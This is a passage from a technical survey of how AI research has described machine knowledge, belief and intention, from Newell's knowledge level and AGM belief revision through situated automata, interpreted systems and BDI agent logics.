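The vision scientist David Marr proposed a different kind of level, separating what a system computes, the procedure it uses and the hardware that runs it. In *Exploring the Reality of the Knowledge Level*, Young and West (2018) classify Marr's levels as epistemological, or ways of inquiring into a system, and Newell's as ontological, or part of what exists. The two schemes are compatible, because one can ask Marr's questions about each of Newell's levels. Young and West read Newell as a pragmatist, for whom a general concept is real through its practical effects. On this reading, the reality of the knowledge level depends on context.

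Newell's argument is stronger for the lower levels than for the knowledge level, which he was adding. Engineers can build a logic circuit to order, and its description determines its behaviour, but neither is true at the knowledge level. Newell called the prospect of a technology that would produce only rational systems "mostly hope", and he proposed the level's existence as a hypothesis that could be false. His argument does establish that whether a system fits a knowledge-level description is a fact about the system, a claim Dennett could also accept. Many people used the idea, but Basden (2001), in a paper also called *The Knowledge Level*, found that they had seldom debated Newell's theory of levels itself.

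### Giving up a belief

In Newell's outline, an agent never loses knowledge, and its actions can only add more. Real agents also have to give up beliefs. Suppose a program believes that the bakery is open (p) and that the butcher's is open (q), and then has reason to stop believing p.

The standard theory of such changes comes from *On the Logic of Theory Change* (1985), by the legal theorist Carlos Alchourrón, the philosopher Peter Gärdenfors and the logician David Makinson. It is known as AGM, after their initials. AGM represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set K, which contains all its own logical consequences. Cn(A) is the set of everything that follows from the sentences in A, so K = Cn(K). An agent that stores the sentences A has the belief set Cn(A), which is also the knowledge that Newell would ascribe to it.

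AGM call giving up a belief contraction and write the result as K ÷ p. They require it to satisfy six basic postulates:

- K ÷ p contains all its own consequences.
- K ÷ p contains nothing that was not in K.
- If p was not in K, nothing changes.
- K ÷ p does not contain p, unless p is a logical truth.
- If p and r are logically equivalent, K ÷ p = K ÷ r.
- Adding p back to K ÷ p restores everything in K. This postulate is called recovery.

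One can construct a contraction from the largest subsets of K that don't imply p. A selection function picks the best of these subsets, and K ÷ p consists of the sentences that all the chosen subsets share. AGM proved that an operation satisfies the six postulates exactly when one can construct it this way.

If p and q are the only basic sentences in the language, the program's belief set has two such subsets. One contains the consequences of q. The other contains the consequences of "p if and only if q", which the program believes because it believes both p and q. If the program selects the first subset, it still believes that the butcher's is open. If it selects the second, it believes only that the shops are both open or both shut. If it selects both, it keeps only what they share, which is "if the bakery is open, so is the butcher's". All three outcomes satisfy every postulate, so the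 belief set and the sentence to be given up don't determine what remains.

### Belief sets and belief bases

A computer can't store an infinite belief set, so it stores a finite list of sentences, called a belief base, and derives other beliefs when it needs them. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson and other supporters of a rival approach to belief change apply contraction to this base. To give up p, the program removes as few stored sentences as it can to stop the rest from implying p.

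One program has received separate reports about the two shops and stores {p, q}, while another has received a single report that both are open and stores {p and q}.

| Base | Believes now | Base after giving up p | Believes afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| {p, q} | p, q and all their consequences | {q} | q and its consequences |
| {p and q} | p, q and all their consequences | { } | only logical truths |

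Before the change, the two programs have the same beliefs. To give up p, the program that stores two sentences deletes one and keeps the other. The program that stores one sentence has to delete it, because it implies p, and then has no belief about the butcher's.

This fails the translate-and-update test from the first section. Translating a base into a belief set means taking its consequences, so a higher-level rule U would have to satisfy

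Cn(A after giving up p) = U(Cn(A), p) for every base A.

Both bases have the same consequences and receive the same instruction, but they end with different consequences, so U can't exist. Belief sets still supervene on bases, since two programs can't differ in what they believe without differing in what they store. The belief set fully describes what a program believes now, but what the program will believe after a retraction depends on what it stores at the lower level.

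In *A Knowledge Level Analysis of Belief Revision* (1989), the computer scientist Bernhard Nebel worked out what one must add to the belief set to make the levels match. He used an AGM selection function that selects the subsets of K that keep as much of the base as possible. With the base {p, q}, only the subset that contains the consequences of q keeps a stored sentence, so the function selects that subset and the program retains q. With the base {p and q}, neither subset keeps the stored sentence, so the function selects both and the program retains only "if p, then q".

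The base procedure had left this second program with nothing. The discrepancy comes from recovery, because a program that has deleted its only sentence can't get q back by adding p. Nebel removed the discrepancy by having the base procedure also store the sentence "either everything in the old base is true, or p is false". For the base {p and q}, this sentence is equivalent to "if p, then q", and for {p, q} it adds nothing, since q already implies it. He proved that with this addition the two methods always agree for finite bases. If the program then accepts that the bakery is shut, the added sentence makes no difference, because it follows from "p is false".

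So we can describe base revision at the knowledge level, but only if we include a selection function that depends on how the program stores its beliefs. Similarly, the thermostat's three-way belief in the previous section had an update rule only once we included the setting. A selection function chosen for the belief set K also covers only one change. AGM don't specify which function the agent should use on its new belief set, whereas a program that revises its base already has a new base for the next contraction.

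### Which level should revision follow?

Hansson defends bases on the ground that some beliefs have no support of their own. Neither program was told that the bakery is open if and only if the butcher's is. Each believes this only because it believes that both are open. When the program gives up p, it can't keep both this sentence and q, because together they imply p. The AGM construction treats the choice between them as open, even though the program no longer has any reason to believe the sentence once it gives up p.

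He made a similar argument against recovery. Someone reads in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then learns that the book is a novel and gives up the belief that she had any child. Later, a reliable source tells the reader that she had a child. Recovery requires the reader to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, although the only source for that is the novel. If the reader had stored the book's two claims as separate sentences and deleted both, the reader would now believe only that she had a child.

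Defenders of belief sets answer that a storage format is not evidence about the shops. A program that splits each conjunction into two sentences on arrival learns nothing extra, yet it will later keep a belief that another program loses. In 1988 the computer scientist Mukesh Dalal proposed that revision should not depend on syntax. His rule compares possible worlds and keeps those that differ from the old ones in the fewest basic sentences. Before the change, both programs allow only the world where both shops are open. If they learn that the bakery is shut, the closest world is the one where only the bakery is shut, so both still believe that the butcher's is open.

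Dalal's rule doesn't depend on the base, but it does depend on the vocabulary. Suppose we replace the basic sentence q with r, "the shops are both open or both shut". In the old world, p and r were both true. If p becomes false, the closest world is the one where r remains true, so both shops are shut. Changing which sentences count as basic has reversed the conclusion about the butcher's, even though the beliefs and the news are the same.

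Defenders of belief sets can also say that if it matters whether the news came in one report or two, the programs should have beliefs about the reports, in which case the programs' belief sets would differ from the start. Gärdenfors argued that people often go on believing something after forgetting why they came to believe it, so an account of belief can't require them to keep track of their reasons.

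These replies show how an agent could revise its beliefs by a rule at the knowledge level, but not that a particular machine does so. A program that stores one conjunction and deletes it whole will lose q even if Dalal's rule is the better one, so anyone who wants to predict what that program will do must look at its base.

### Agents built in layers

The relation between levels was also a practical problem for robot designers. According to *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998), most AI researchers until the mid-1980s thought that a mobile robot should have a sensing system to model the world, a planning system, and a system to execute the plan. Robots that reasoned this way reacted too slowly to a changing world. Rodney Brooks then introduced the subsumption architecture, which connects sensing closely to action and has no separate level of explicit knowledge. Subsumption robots reacted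 quickly but had difficulty pursuing several long-range goals. Layered architectures combine quick reactions with slower reasoning.

Layers are parts of a machine that run side by side and exchange messages, whereas Newell's knowledge level and symbol level are two descriptions of the whole machine. Even a layer that stores explicit beliefs consists of data structures and procedures, so its workings belong to the symbol level.

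In *Supervenience in Dynamic-World Planning*, Spector (1992) ordered the layers of a planning program by their epistemological "distance from the world". Layers close to the world represent what the agent is sensing and doing, and more distant layers represent what it can know only through the closer ones. Spector called this relation supervenience and treated other common forms of abstraction as special cases of it. He and his supervisor James Hendler later reduced the design to one constraint, that knowledge about the world passes up through the layers and goals pass down.

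Suppose a household robot's goal is to serve coffee. An upper layer passes down the goal of filling a cup, and a lower layer turns this into movements of the arm. The lower layer measures the coffee continuously but need not pass every measurement up, because a few values can be enough. In a similar example from *Agent Architectures and Hierarchical Control*, a robot needs to know only whether a cup is empty, partly full or full to predict what happens if someone turns it upside down.

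Spector also related his ordering to nonmonotonic reasoning, in which new information can make an agent withdraw a conclusion. For example, the robot's upper layer might assume that a cup stays where the robot put it, but it must drop that assumption if the camera shows an empty table. Goals passed down from the upper layer can lead the robot to change the world, but they aren't evidence about it, so a plan to serve coffee gives the lower layer no reason to report that a cup is there.

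Spector's layers need not satisfy supervenience in the philosophers' sense, which must hold in possible cases as well as actual ones (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Supervenience and Determination*). Two robots can have identical sensor readings now but different beliefs in their upper layers, because only one of them saw someone put a cup in the cupboard an hour ago. Their beliefs supervene on their whole internal states, including memory, but not on their lower layers' states.

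*A Grounded Layered Architecture with Integrated Reasoning for Autonomous Agents* (Hexmoor, Lammens and Shapiro, 1992) describes a design with three layers. The Knowledge Level reasons and plans with explicit representations. The Perceptuo-Motor Level runs learned routines such as steering along a road. The Sensori-Actuator Level contains the most basic movements and the reflexes. As in Spector's design, data mainly move up and control mainly moves down. The main difference is that a lower layer can also take control from a higher one.

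"Alignment", a correspondence between the ways in which different layers represent the same thing, ties the representations together. The upper layer generally has less detail, but in one example it makes distinctions that the lower layer lacks, so alignment there is not a coarse-graining. The Perceptuo-Motor Level represents weights relative to what the robot can lift. If the limit is 100 kilograms, it represents weights of 1,000 and 10,000 kilograms identically, while the Knowledge Level can represent them differently. The Knowledge Level can also represent abstract concepts that have no counterpart below. No map from perceptuo-motor states could recover these distinctions.

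Hexmoor and colleagues gave no general conditions under which layers, once aligned, stay aligned. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2024) gives such conditions for actions, using a logic of action. The conditions ensure that each sequence of low-level actions carries out exactly one sequence of high-level actions. An observer can then track the agent's low-level actions and report them in high-level terms, for example to a client.

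A reflex can briefly take control of behaviour away from beliefs. Hexmoor and colleagues describe a robot that uses a perceptuo-motor routine to keep to the middle of a hallway. When it comes too close to an obstacle, a reflex stops it and turns it slightly, and both higher layers receive a signal. The routine then resumes and can steer around the obstacle or carry on as before, or the Knowledge Level can cancel it. Hexmoor and colleagues say that in Brooks's design the interrupted behaviour would receive no such signal. It would be wrong to explain the turn by the robot's belief that there was an obstacle ahead, because the Knowledge Level receives information about the obstacle only as the reflex happens. In *Supervenient Hierarchies of Behaviors*, Seeliger and Hendler (1994) went further towards doing without such beliefs. They merged Spector's ordering with Brooks's architecture in a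 vacuuming robot and argued that one can program effective behaviour without any explicit planning.

Learning can separate beliefs from behaviour for longer. Hexmoor and colleagues built a simulated fighter pilot that could choose its moves in two ways. In the "long loop" it reasoned from explicit rules at the Knowledge Level. In the "short loop" it used an automaton, a set of states with transitions triggered by sensations. They planned to store moves the pilot had worked out at the Knowledge Level in the automaton, so that it would need the long loop only where it had no stored move. The pilot might then make the same move in the same situation before and after learning, and an observer could explain it both times by the same belief about the enemy plane. Changing the rule behind that belief could change the move before learning, but afterwards the pilot would still make the stored move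 until something altered the automaton.

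## 1985 to 1995: Knowledge as a correlation between machine and environment

Once the simulated pilot's moves are in its automaton, the automaton chooses them without using any sentence about the enemy plane. The usual view in AI was that a machine knew a fact only if it stored a sentence expressing that fact or could derive one from other stored sentences, so such an automaton knew nothing about the plane. In *Formal Theories Of Knowledge In AI and Robotics* (1985), the computer scientist Stanley Rosenschein instead defined a machine's knowledge by how its state relates to the state of its environment over time, whether or not it stores any sentences.

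Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling developed this idea into situated-automata theory for a practical reason. *The Synthesis of Intelligent Real-Time Systems* (Rosenschein and Kaelbling, 1990) explains that a robot has to react continuously. Deriving facts from stored sentences often takes too long, as does keeping those sentences consistent with a changing world.

### What a state carries

The theory starts from the possible histories of a machine together with its environment. These include only histories that fit the laws of nature and the designer's assumptions. Call any moment in one of these histories a situation. A proposition is the set of situations in which it is true. If M(x) is the set of situations in which the machine is in state x, then

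a machine in state x knows φ if φ is true in every situation in M(x).

Rosenschein and Kaelbling also say that x carries the information that φ. M(x) is the strongest proposition that the machine knows.

Suppose a thermostat's sensor is always accurate. Its register then reads 15 only when the room is at 15 degrees, so by Rosenschein's definition the thermostat knows the temperature. Another machine might carry the same information in a voltage. McCarthy doubted that one belief predicate could cover all machines in all worlds. Rosenschein's definition does cover them all, but it defines knowledge, which can't be false, rather than belief.

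Defining knowledge as correlation also attributes knowledge to very simple things. If only sunlight could have warmed a stone, the warm stone knows under this definition that the sun has been shining, although it believes nothing by McCarthy's economy criterion. Rosenschein and Kaelbling (1986), in *The synthesis of digital machines with provable epistemic properties*, treated even the logic gates inside a machine as agents with knowledge. Suppose sensors on two doors feed an OR gate, whose output is on if at least one sensor is on. Each sensor's wire can carry the information that its own door is open, but when the gate's output is on, it carries only the information that at least one door is open. Any component that gives the same output for different inputs can lose information in this way.

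Joining components never loses information. If one wire's value guarantees p and another's guarantees q, the pair guarantees both, because M(a, b) is the intersection of M(a) and M(b). Rosenschein called this property spatial monotonicity. It lets designers build parts of a machine separately and still work out what the whole machine knows.

### Why this knowledge satisfies S5

Modal logics of knowledge add an operator K, "the machine knows that", to ordinary logic. Rosenschein's definition satisfies all the principles of one such logic, S5, because it groups situations by the machine's state. Each situation belongs to exactly one group, and Kφ is true in a situation if φ is true throughout its group.

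| Principle | Content | Why it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | if Kφ and K(φ → ψ), then Kψ | φ and φ → ψ are true throughout the group, so ψ is too |
| Truth | if Kφ, then φ | the actual situation belongs to its own group |
| Positive introspection | if Kφ, then KKφ | Kφ has the same truth value throughout a group |
| Negative introspection | if not Kφ, then K(not Kφ) | the same reason |
| Generalisation | if φ is valid, then Kφ | φ is true throughout every group |

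Philosophers have objected that some of these principles don't hold for people, who don't draw every conclusion from what they know and are often unaware of what they don't know. Fagin, Halpern and Vardi (1986), in *What Can Machines Know?*, reply that the principles aren't controversial for knowledge that an outside observer ascribes. McCarthy's thermostat had no beliefs about its own beliefs, but under the new definition, a thermostat that doesn't know who won the battle of Waterloo knows that it doesn't know. This means only that it lacks that knowledge in every situation where it is in the same internal state.

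### Updating what the machine knows

A designer usually begins with what the machine ought to know and has to find a circuit. Rosenschein showed that the circuit follows from four things:

- M(x), the intended meaning of each internal state x
- I(s), the proposition that each input s guarantees
- Next(φ), the strongest proposition that must be true one step after φ is true
- R(φ), the internal state that best represents φ

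R may lose information but must never add any, so φ has to imply M(R(φ)). The update function is then

u(x, s) = R(Next(M(x) ∩ I(s))).

The machine starts in the state R(φ₀), where φ₀ describes how the world begins. At each step, it combines what its current state and the input each guarantee, then moves to the state that best represents what must be true a step later.

We can prove by induction that the machine's states always have their intended meanings. The meaning of the starting state is true because R adds nothing to φ₀. Suppose the meaning of the current state is true and the input is reliable. Then M(x) ∩ I(s) is true now, so Next(M(x) ∩ I(s)) is true at the next step. Since R again adds nothing, the meaning of the new state is also true.

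This condition is weaker than the translate-and-update requirement of the first section, under which both routes had to give the same result. Here Next(M(x) ∩ I(s)) only has to imply M(u(x, s)), so the machine can know less than an ideal reasoner would, but everything it knows is still true. Rosenschein gives the example of a memory location that stores a lower bound on Fred's age. Given the bounds 14 and 16, it keeps 16. If the machine learned that Fred was either 14 or 40, it could store only "at least 14".

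*Acting to Gain Information* (Rosenschein, Burns and colleagues, 1993) describes a machine that would lose no information. It has one internal state for every set of environment states, and at each step it moves to the internal state for the set that could come next. These sets are the beliefs without probabilities from the first section. Such a machine soon gets too big. An environment with twenty yes-or-no features has about a million states, so recording which of them remain possible takes about a million bits. A practical machine represents only some of the sets, and approximates any other set by the smallest representable set that contains it.

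### The latch and the door

Suppose a sensor reports "open" only when a door is open, though it sometimes misses an open door. The sensor sets a latch, a one-bit memory that starts at 0 and changes permanently to 1 after the first report.

In a world where opened doors stay open, a latch at 1 carries the information that the door is open, because the sensor must have detected the open door at some earlier step. If doors can close, the latch may still be at 1 after someone has shut the door, so the same circuit carries only the information that the door has been open. In both worlds, a latch at 0 carries no information about whether the door is open, because the sensor may have missed an open door.

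The update formula gives the same answer. Let 1 mean "the door is open", and let 0 guarantee nothing.

| Latch | Sensor | Certain now | Certain next if doors stay open | Certain next if doors can close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no report | nothing | nothing | nothing |
| 0 | "open" | door is open | door is open | door has been open |
| 1 | no report | door is open | door is open | door has been open |
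| 1 | "open" | door is open | door is open | door has been open |

If doors stay open, the formula puts the machine in state 1 after each of the last three rows, which is what the latch does. If doors can close, no entry in the last column guarantees that the door is open, so the formula produces a machine that never leaves state 0. The designer can get the latch back by letting state 1 mean "the door has been open".

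Two such latches, one in each world, could go through the same sequence of reports while both doors stayed open. They would still know different things, because only one of the doors could have closed. What a machine knows therefore supervenes on its internal state and the set of possible histories together, not on its internal state alone. Putnam's Twin Earth also makes content depend on the environment as well as on internal state, but here content depends on what could have happened as well as on what did.

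The possible histories also depend on the machine's own behaviour. Suppose doors can close, but only if the robot closes them, and its program never does so. The robot's latch then carries the information that the door is open after all. If someone rewrites the program so that the robot sometimes closes doors, the latch will carry less information, even though the latch and the sensor are unchanged. Rosenschein and Kaelbling point out that, in general, a state carries more information the more the designer constrains the rest of the system, including its actions.

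### Compiling knowledge into circuits

Rosenschein's compiler, Ruler, takes a description of the environment and of what the programmer wants the machine to track, and produces a circuit. Wooldridge (1994), in *Rosenschein and Kaelbling – situated automata*, quotes an example from Kaelbling. The programmer states that an input bit is on only when it is raining, that the ground is wet whenever it rains, and that wet ground stays wet until the sun comes out, and asks for an output bit that is on only if the ground is wet. If another input indicates whether the sun is out, the circuit can be a latch that rain switches on and sun switches off, and it contains none of the programmer's sentences.

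Ruler performs all its inference before the machine runs, by proving what must be true at the next step. The programmer can stop it early and still get a correct circuit, though the circuit may carry less information than it could have. Each update takes a fixed time, but a faster circuit may need more hardware. For example, a circuit two gates deep can compute any function from bits to bits, but it may need exponentially many gates. Kaelbling (1993), in *Representation and Learning in Situated Agents*, held that stored symbols are often inefficient and hard to keep correct, but preferable in some cases.

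### Goals as information

Kaelbling designed a second compiler, Gapps, for choosing actions. The programmer gives it a top-level goal and rules for reducing goals to simpler ones, and it produces a circuit that pairs conditions with actions. In one example, a robot's goals, in order of priority, are to avoid crashing, to get a block into a certain room and to avoid bothering people. The robot normally pushes the block. If the block is in a corner, the robot can't get into position without hitting the wall, so it asks someone to move the block. Once the block is clear of the corner, the robot goes back to pushing. Gapps built the priorities into the circuit in advance, so the circuit only has to select an action whose condition is true. An observer might still say that the robot weighed its goals and decided to bother someone.

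Rosenschein and Kaelbling also wanted to describe goals that change while a machine runs. They defined these in terms of knowledge and a fixed top-level goal N, which they called "Nirvana":

a machine in state x has the goal p if, in state x, it knows that p implies N.

Subgoals follow from this definition. If q is a goal and the machine knows that p implies q, then it also knows that p implies N, so p is a goal too. An impossible proposition implies everything and so is always a goal, but Rosenschein and Kaelbling set such trivial goals aside. Another odd consequence is that a machine that knows N is already true has every proposition as a goal.

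Suppose a hungry agent can reach two drawers, the right one containing a sandwich and the left one an apple. If one of its state variables carries all this information, opening either drawer is a goal. A second variable, computed from the first, may carry only the information about the sandwich. Rosenschein and Kaelbling regard losing the information about the apple and becoming committed to opening the right drawer as two descriptions of the same change.

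### Correlations that sometimes fail

Under the definition so far, a state carries φ only if φ is true whenever the machine is in that state. If the door sensor could ever give a false alarm, the latch would not count as knowing anything about the door. Rosenschein and Michal Irani therefore developed a probabilistic version of the theory, in which a state can make φ likely without guaranteeing it.

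Spatial monotonicity then fails. Suppose a door is equally likely to be open or closed, and sensor A is right 90 per cent of the time. If A reports "open", the door is open with probability 0.9. Suppose sensor B, which is right 99 per cent of the time and errs independently of A, reports "closed". The odds that the door is open are now 9 to 99, a probability of about 0.08. A designer who has shown that the door is probably open when A reports "open" can't rely on that result once A is part of a larger machine.

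Rosenschein and Irani dealt with this by having the designer assert bounds on the probability of certain propositions given only part of the machine's state, and they built a prototype compiler that worked from these assertions. Rosenschein and colleagues later pointed out that actions cause a similar difficulty. The chance that a door is still open depends on how often the robot closes doors, so the designer can't work out what the sensing part of the machine knows before deciding what the acting part does.

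### Interpreted systems

Researchers on distributed computing, in which several programs cooperate by exchanging messages, arrived at the same definition of knowledge. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) treated communication as a change in what the parts of a system know. *Reasoning About Knowledge* (Fagin, Halpern and colleagues, 1995) set out the full framework. A global state consists of each agent's local state and the environment's state. A run gives the global state at every time, and a system is a set of possible runs. An observer turns a system into an interpreted system by adding an interpretation, which specifies the basic propositions that are true in each global state.

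An agent knows φ at a given point in a run if φ is true at every point, in every run of the system, where the agent has the same local state. With several agents, the definition also covers what each knows about the others' knowledge.

In Fagin and colleagues' main example, a sender must send one bit to a receiver over a line that can lose any message in either direction. The sender sends the bit every round until an acknowledgement arrives, and the receiver sends an acknowledgement every round after it gets the bit. The receiver's local state is "nothing yet", 0 or 1. It is in state 1 only in runs where the sender's bit is 1, so in that state it knows the bit. When an acknowledgement arrives, the sender knows that the receiver knows the bit.

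The receiver never knows that an acknowledgement has arrived, because the sender may have stopped sending after receiving one, or its messages may have been lost. If the sender acknowledged the acknowledgement, it wouldn't know whether that message had arrived either. But the designer can now state that the sender may safely stop exactly when it knows that the receiver knows the bit. Whether the sender knows this also depends on which runs are possible. If the line never lost messages, a sender that remembered transmitting the bit would know at once that the receiver knows it.

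Fagin, Halpern and Vardi showed that assumptions about a system can also rule out states of knowledge that S5 allows. Suppose a robot, Alice, doesn't know whether p is true. She does know that either p is true and another robot, Bob, knows it, or p is false and Bob doesn't know that it is false. The robots first observe their environment separately, then exchange only honest messages, and never forget anything. If p were false, Bob could tell Alice that he didn't know p, and she would conclude that it was false. But if neither robot knew anything about p beforehand, they couldn't learn that it was false just by talking. So p must be true whenever Alice is in this state, which means that she knows p. This contradicts the assumption that she doesn't know whether p is true, so the state is impossible.

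It becomes possible if p is "the line between us is working". Once a greeting from Alice has reached Bob, he knows that the line works, but she can't tell whether the greeting arrived. It also becomes possible if Bob can forget, as a machine with a finite memory generally must. The principles of S5 hold in all these cases, but under the stricter assumptions some truths about knowledge don't follow from them.

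*‘Interpreted Systems’ and Epistemic Logic* (Sergot, 2008) describes a common complaint that the abstract possible worlds of modal logic had no clear connection with the states of a real program. Interpreted systems also answered this complaint, because their worlds are points in a program's runs. Other researchers later built logics of belief and intention on the same basis.

### Objections and replies

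Knowledge defined in this way can't be false, which makes it hard to explain mistakes. Suppose the door sensor breaks and reads "open" at a closed door, and the robot drives into it. The natural explanation is that the robot falsely believed the door was open. But if the possible histories include broken sensors, the latch never carried any information about the door, and if they don't, the theory doesn't cover the accident. What a machine knows therefore depends partly on which faults the designer leaves out of the possible histories.

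Fagin and colleagues reply that one can define belief by changing which situations count as possible for the agent, so that the actual situation may be left out. We could say, for example, that the robot believes φ if φ is true in every situation where it has the same state as now and its sensor works. The robot at the closed door then believes, falsely, that the door is open. Belief defined this way satisfies introspection but not the truth principle, which Fagin and colleagues note many philosophers take to separate knowledge from belief. Someone still has to decide which situations count as normal. Work from the 2020s on Bayesian interpretations of machines allows beliefs that are consistent over time but wrong.

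Closure under logical consequence is a separate difficulty. Suppose someone picks two large primes and a machine stores their product. Only one pair of primes has that product, so the machine knows the primes, even if it cannot factor the number. Even a stone can know laws of nature. In Kaelbling's world, it knows that rain makes the ground wet, because this is true in every situation.

Fagin and colleagues answer that they don't assume agents compute what they know or can answer questions about it. When engineers say that one process doesn't know that another is faulty, they often mean only that the first process's state is consistent with the second working properly. This defence is reasonable, but it means that knowing something need not affect what a machine does. By this definition, a latch with no output wire knows that the door is open, and the machine that stores the product of two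 primes knows the primes but can't open a lock that has them as its combination.

In Rosenschein and Kaelbling's designs, the action circuit takes its input from the sensing circuit, so the designer knows which information the machine uses. In other machines, one has to find this out separately. Even in their designs, the mechanism can operate without the knowledge. If someone sets the latch to 1 by hand, the robot will drive at the door just as it would after a signal from the sensor. If the possible histories exclude such tampering, the definition doesn't apply to this case, but the circuit diagram still explains what the robot does.

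Goals depend on the designer even more than knowledge does. Rosenschein and Kaelbling concede that a fixed goal is only a specification, and that ascribing it to the machine is "somewhat superfluous". Their definition derives changing goals from N, but the designer chooses N. Suppose a robot drives out through an open door into the corridor. Two observers who agree about every possible history of the robot must agree about everything it knows. But if one takes N to be reaching the corridor and the other takes it to be leaving the room, only the second will count climbing out of the window as one of its goals. The correlation between the robot and its environment doesn't determine which of them is right.

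## 1990 to 2010: Logics of belief, desire and intention for real programs

Rosenschein and Kaelbling derived a machine's changing goals from its knowledge and one fixed goal, with no separate notion of intention. In 1987 the philosopher Michael Bratman had argued that agents with limited time to think need intentions as well as beliefs and desires. A desire is one consideration an agent weighs in deciding what to do, whereas an intention is a decision it has already made and won't reopen without a reason.

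The parcel robot's knowledge and goals didn't settle whether it should take the corridor to the office or the courtyard past the charger. Once it intends to deliver the parcel first, it still wants to recharge just as much, but it stops comparing the routes and works out how to open the office door. If someone asks it to fetch a letter from the courtyard at once, it can refuse without weighing the request, because it can't do that and deliver the parcel first.

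Intentions usually start out incomplete. *BDI Logics* (Meyer, Broersen and Herzig, 2015) describes someone who decides in autumn to visit Paris in spring, and only later chooses a weekend, a train and a way of getting to the station. She drops the intention if she has made the trip, comes to believe it impossible, or abandons a larger intention it served. Bratman concluded that intentions can't be reduced to beliefs and desires. AI researchers used all three attitudes to design software agents, which they called BDI agents.

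### Intention as choice with commitment

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is Choice with Commitment*, analysed intention through the conditions under which an agent may drop its goals. In their logic, each possible world is a single line of events. One accessibility relation gives the worlds compatible with what the agent believes at a given moment, and another gives the worlds it prefers among those. The agent believes φ if φ is true in every world compatible with its beliefs, and prefers φ if φ is true in every preferred world. Meyer and colleagues give a slightly simplified version of the definitions that follow:

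- Achievement goal: AGoal φ = Pref(F φ) and Bel(not φ)
- Persistent goal: PGoal φ = AGoal φ, and AGoal φ lasts until Bel φ or Bel(G not φ)
- Intention: Intend φ = PGoal φ and Bel(F the agent does something that makes φ true)

F means "at some time" and G means "always from now on". A robot intends the parcel to be in the office if it prefers that the parcel get there, believes it isn't there yet, keeps this goal until it believes the parcel has arrived or never will, and believes some action of its own will get it there. The original definition also lets an agent drop a goal for another reason. For example, a student who has forgotten his key plans to climb the dormitory wall, but gives up the plan when someone else opens the door.

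Cohen and Levesque define intention in terms of belief, preference, time and action. Meyer and colleagues find this surprising because Bratman had argued strongly against such a reduction.

The definition does capture one distinction that mattered to Bratman, between what someone intends and the side effects she expects. Someone who intends to go to the dentist and believes it will hurt need not intend the pain. If she stopped believing it would hurt, she would still go but would no longer have pain as a goal, so pain was not a persistent goal. This works only if the belief can change. If she believes throughout that treatment means pain, and then has the treatment, the definition can count the pain as intended.

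It also has the odd consequence that a machine's present intentions depend on its future, because "until" refers to what actually happens later. Suppose two identical robots set off with parcels, and an hour later a technician wipes the memory of one of them. That robot loses its goal without believing that the goal has been achieved or is impossible. By the simplified definition, it never had a persistent goal and so never intended to deliver its parcel, whereas the other robot did. Their internal states were the same when they set off, so intention defined in this way does not supervene on a machine's present internal state.

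### Intention as a third accessibility relation

Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, stayed closer to Bratman and gave intention the same status as belief and desire. Each of their worlds is a tree of moments that branches wherever events could go in different ways. Three accessibility relations, B, G and I, give the worlds that fit the agent's beliefs, goals and intentions at each moment. At time t in world w,

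the agent intends φ if φ is true at t in every world in I(w, t).

Rao and Georgeff then studied conditions that connect the three relations. One condition is that every world in B(w, t) has a subtree in G(w, t), meaning a goal world whose paths all occur in the belief world. If the agent has the goal that φ be possible, each goal world has a path on which φ comes true. Each belief world contains all the paths of some goal world, so it has such a path too, and the agent believes that φ is possible. A similar condition connects goals with intentions. The parcel robot's belief worlds might contain some paths through the corridor and others through the courtyard, while its intention worlds contain only those through the corridor.

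In this logic, commitment is an extra axiom, and different commitment axioms describe different kinds of agent. A blindly committed agent keeps an intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also drops the intention when it no longer believes success is possible.

### The missing link to programs

Suppose we have the complete listing of the robot's program and want to know whether it intends to reach the office. Under Rao and Georgeff's definition, the answer depends on the worlds in I(w, t). The listing contains variables and instructions but no set of worlds, and the logic has no rule for constructing one. Two logicians could give the robot different intention relations that both satisfy every axiom. The robot would then intend to reach the office under one relation and the charger under the other. Cohen and Levesque's relations for belief and preference have the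 same problem.

Wooldridge's *Computationally Grounded Theories of Agency* (2000) turned this complaint into a requirement. A theory of agency is computationally grounded if we can interpret it in terms of a concrete computational model. Without such an interpretation, Wooldridge argued, we can't claim that the theory expresses properties of real systems. He had worked towards this in his 1992 doctoral thesis, which used the histories that a running system produces as the semantics for logics of belief and time, according to *Wooldridge – modelling multi-agent systems*.

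Interpreted systems already met the requirement for knowledge. But beliefs can be false and intentions can fail, so defining them took more than the set of all possible runs.

### Attitudes as sets of runs

Su, Sattar and colleagues (2005), in *Observation-based Model for BDI-Agents*, extended interpreted systems to all three attitudes. They start from K, the set of runs that the whole system can produce, and give each agent three subsets of it. B contains the runs that the agent considers possible, D the runs that it desires, and I the runs in which it acts on its intentions. Every run in D must also be in B. Runs in I need not be in either, because an intended action can miss its goal or lead to something the agent thought impossible. Then

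an agent believes φ at a point if φ is true at every point, in every run in B, where the agent has the same local state.

Replacing B with D or I gives the definitions of desire and intention.

In their first example, a robot cleans a room. K contains the runs in which the room stays clean once it is clean. B contains the runs in K that start with a dirty room, and D contains the runs in B in which the room eventually becomes clean. In the runs in I, the room is clean by the next step. Suppose the robot's local state registers whether the room is dirty, and the room is dirty at the start. The robot then doesn't believe that the room will eventually be clean, because in one run in B it stays dirty forever. It desires that the room be clean at some time, and intends it to be clean at the next step.

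Because D is part of B, an agent desires everything it believes, so this robot also desires that the room be dirty now. Su and colleagues accept this because they read "the agent desires φ" as "the agent's goal implies φ".

A worse problem is that an agent counts as believing every proposition when its local state occurs in no run in B. This would happen to a robot with a clock and a perfect memory if it expected to start in a dirty room but found a clean one. In a second version of the model, each agent has an ordered list of belief sets and uses the first that fits its observations. The agent has similar lists for its goals and intentions.

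To calculate attitudes automatically, Su and colleagues describe a program by a list of yes-or-no variables, a formula for its initial states, a formula for its transitions, and a list of the variables that each agent can observe. Each agent also has three "internal programs" of the same form, whose runs make up B, D and I. They proved that an agent believes φ in a given state exactly when φ is true, according to its belief program, in every state that the belief program can reach and that has the same values for the variables the agent observes. Whether the agent believes φ therefore depends only on those variables. A computer can use the belief program to work out this belief predicate, which is of McCarthy's kind, B(s, p).

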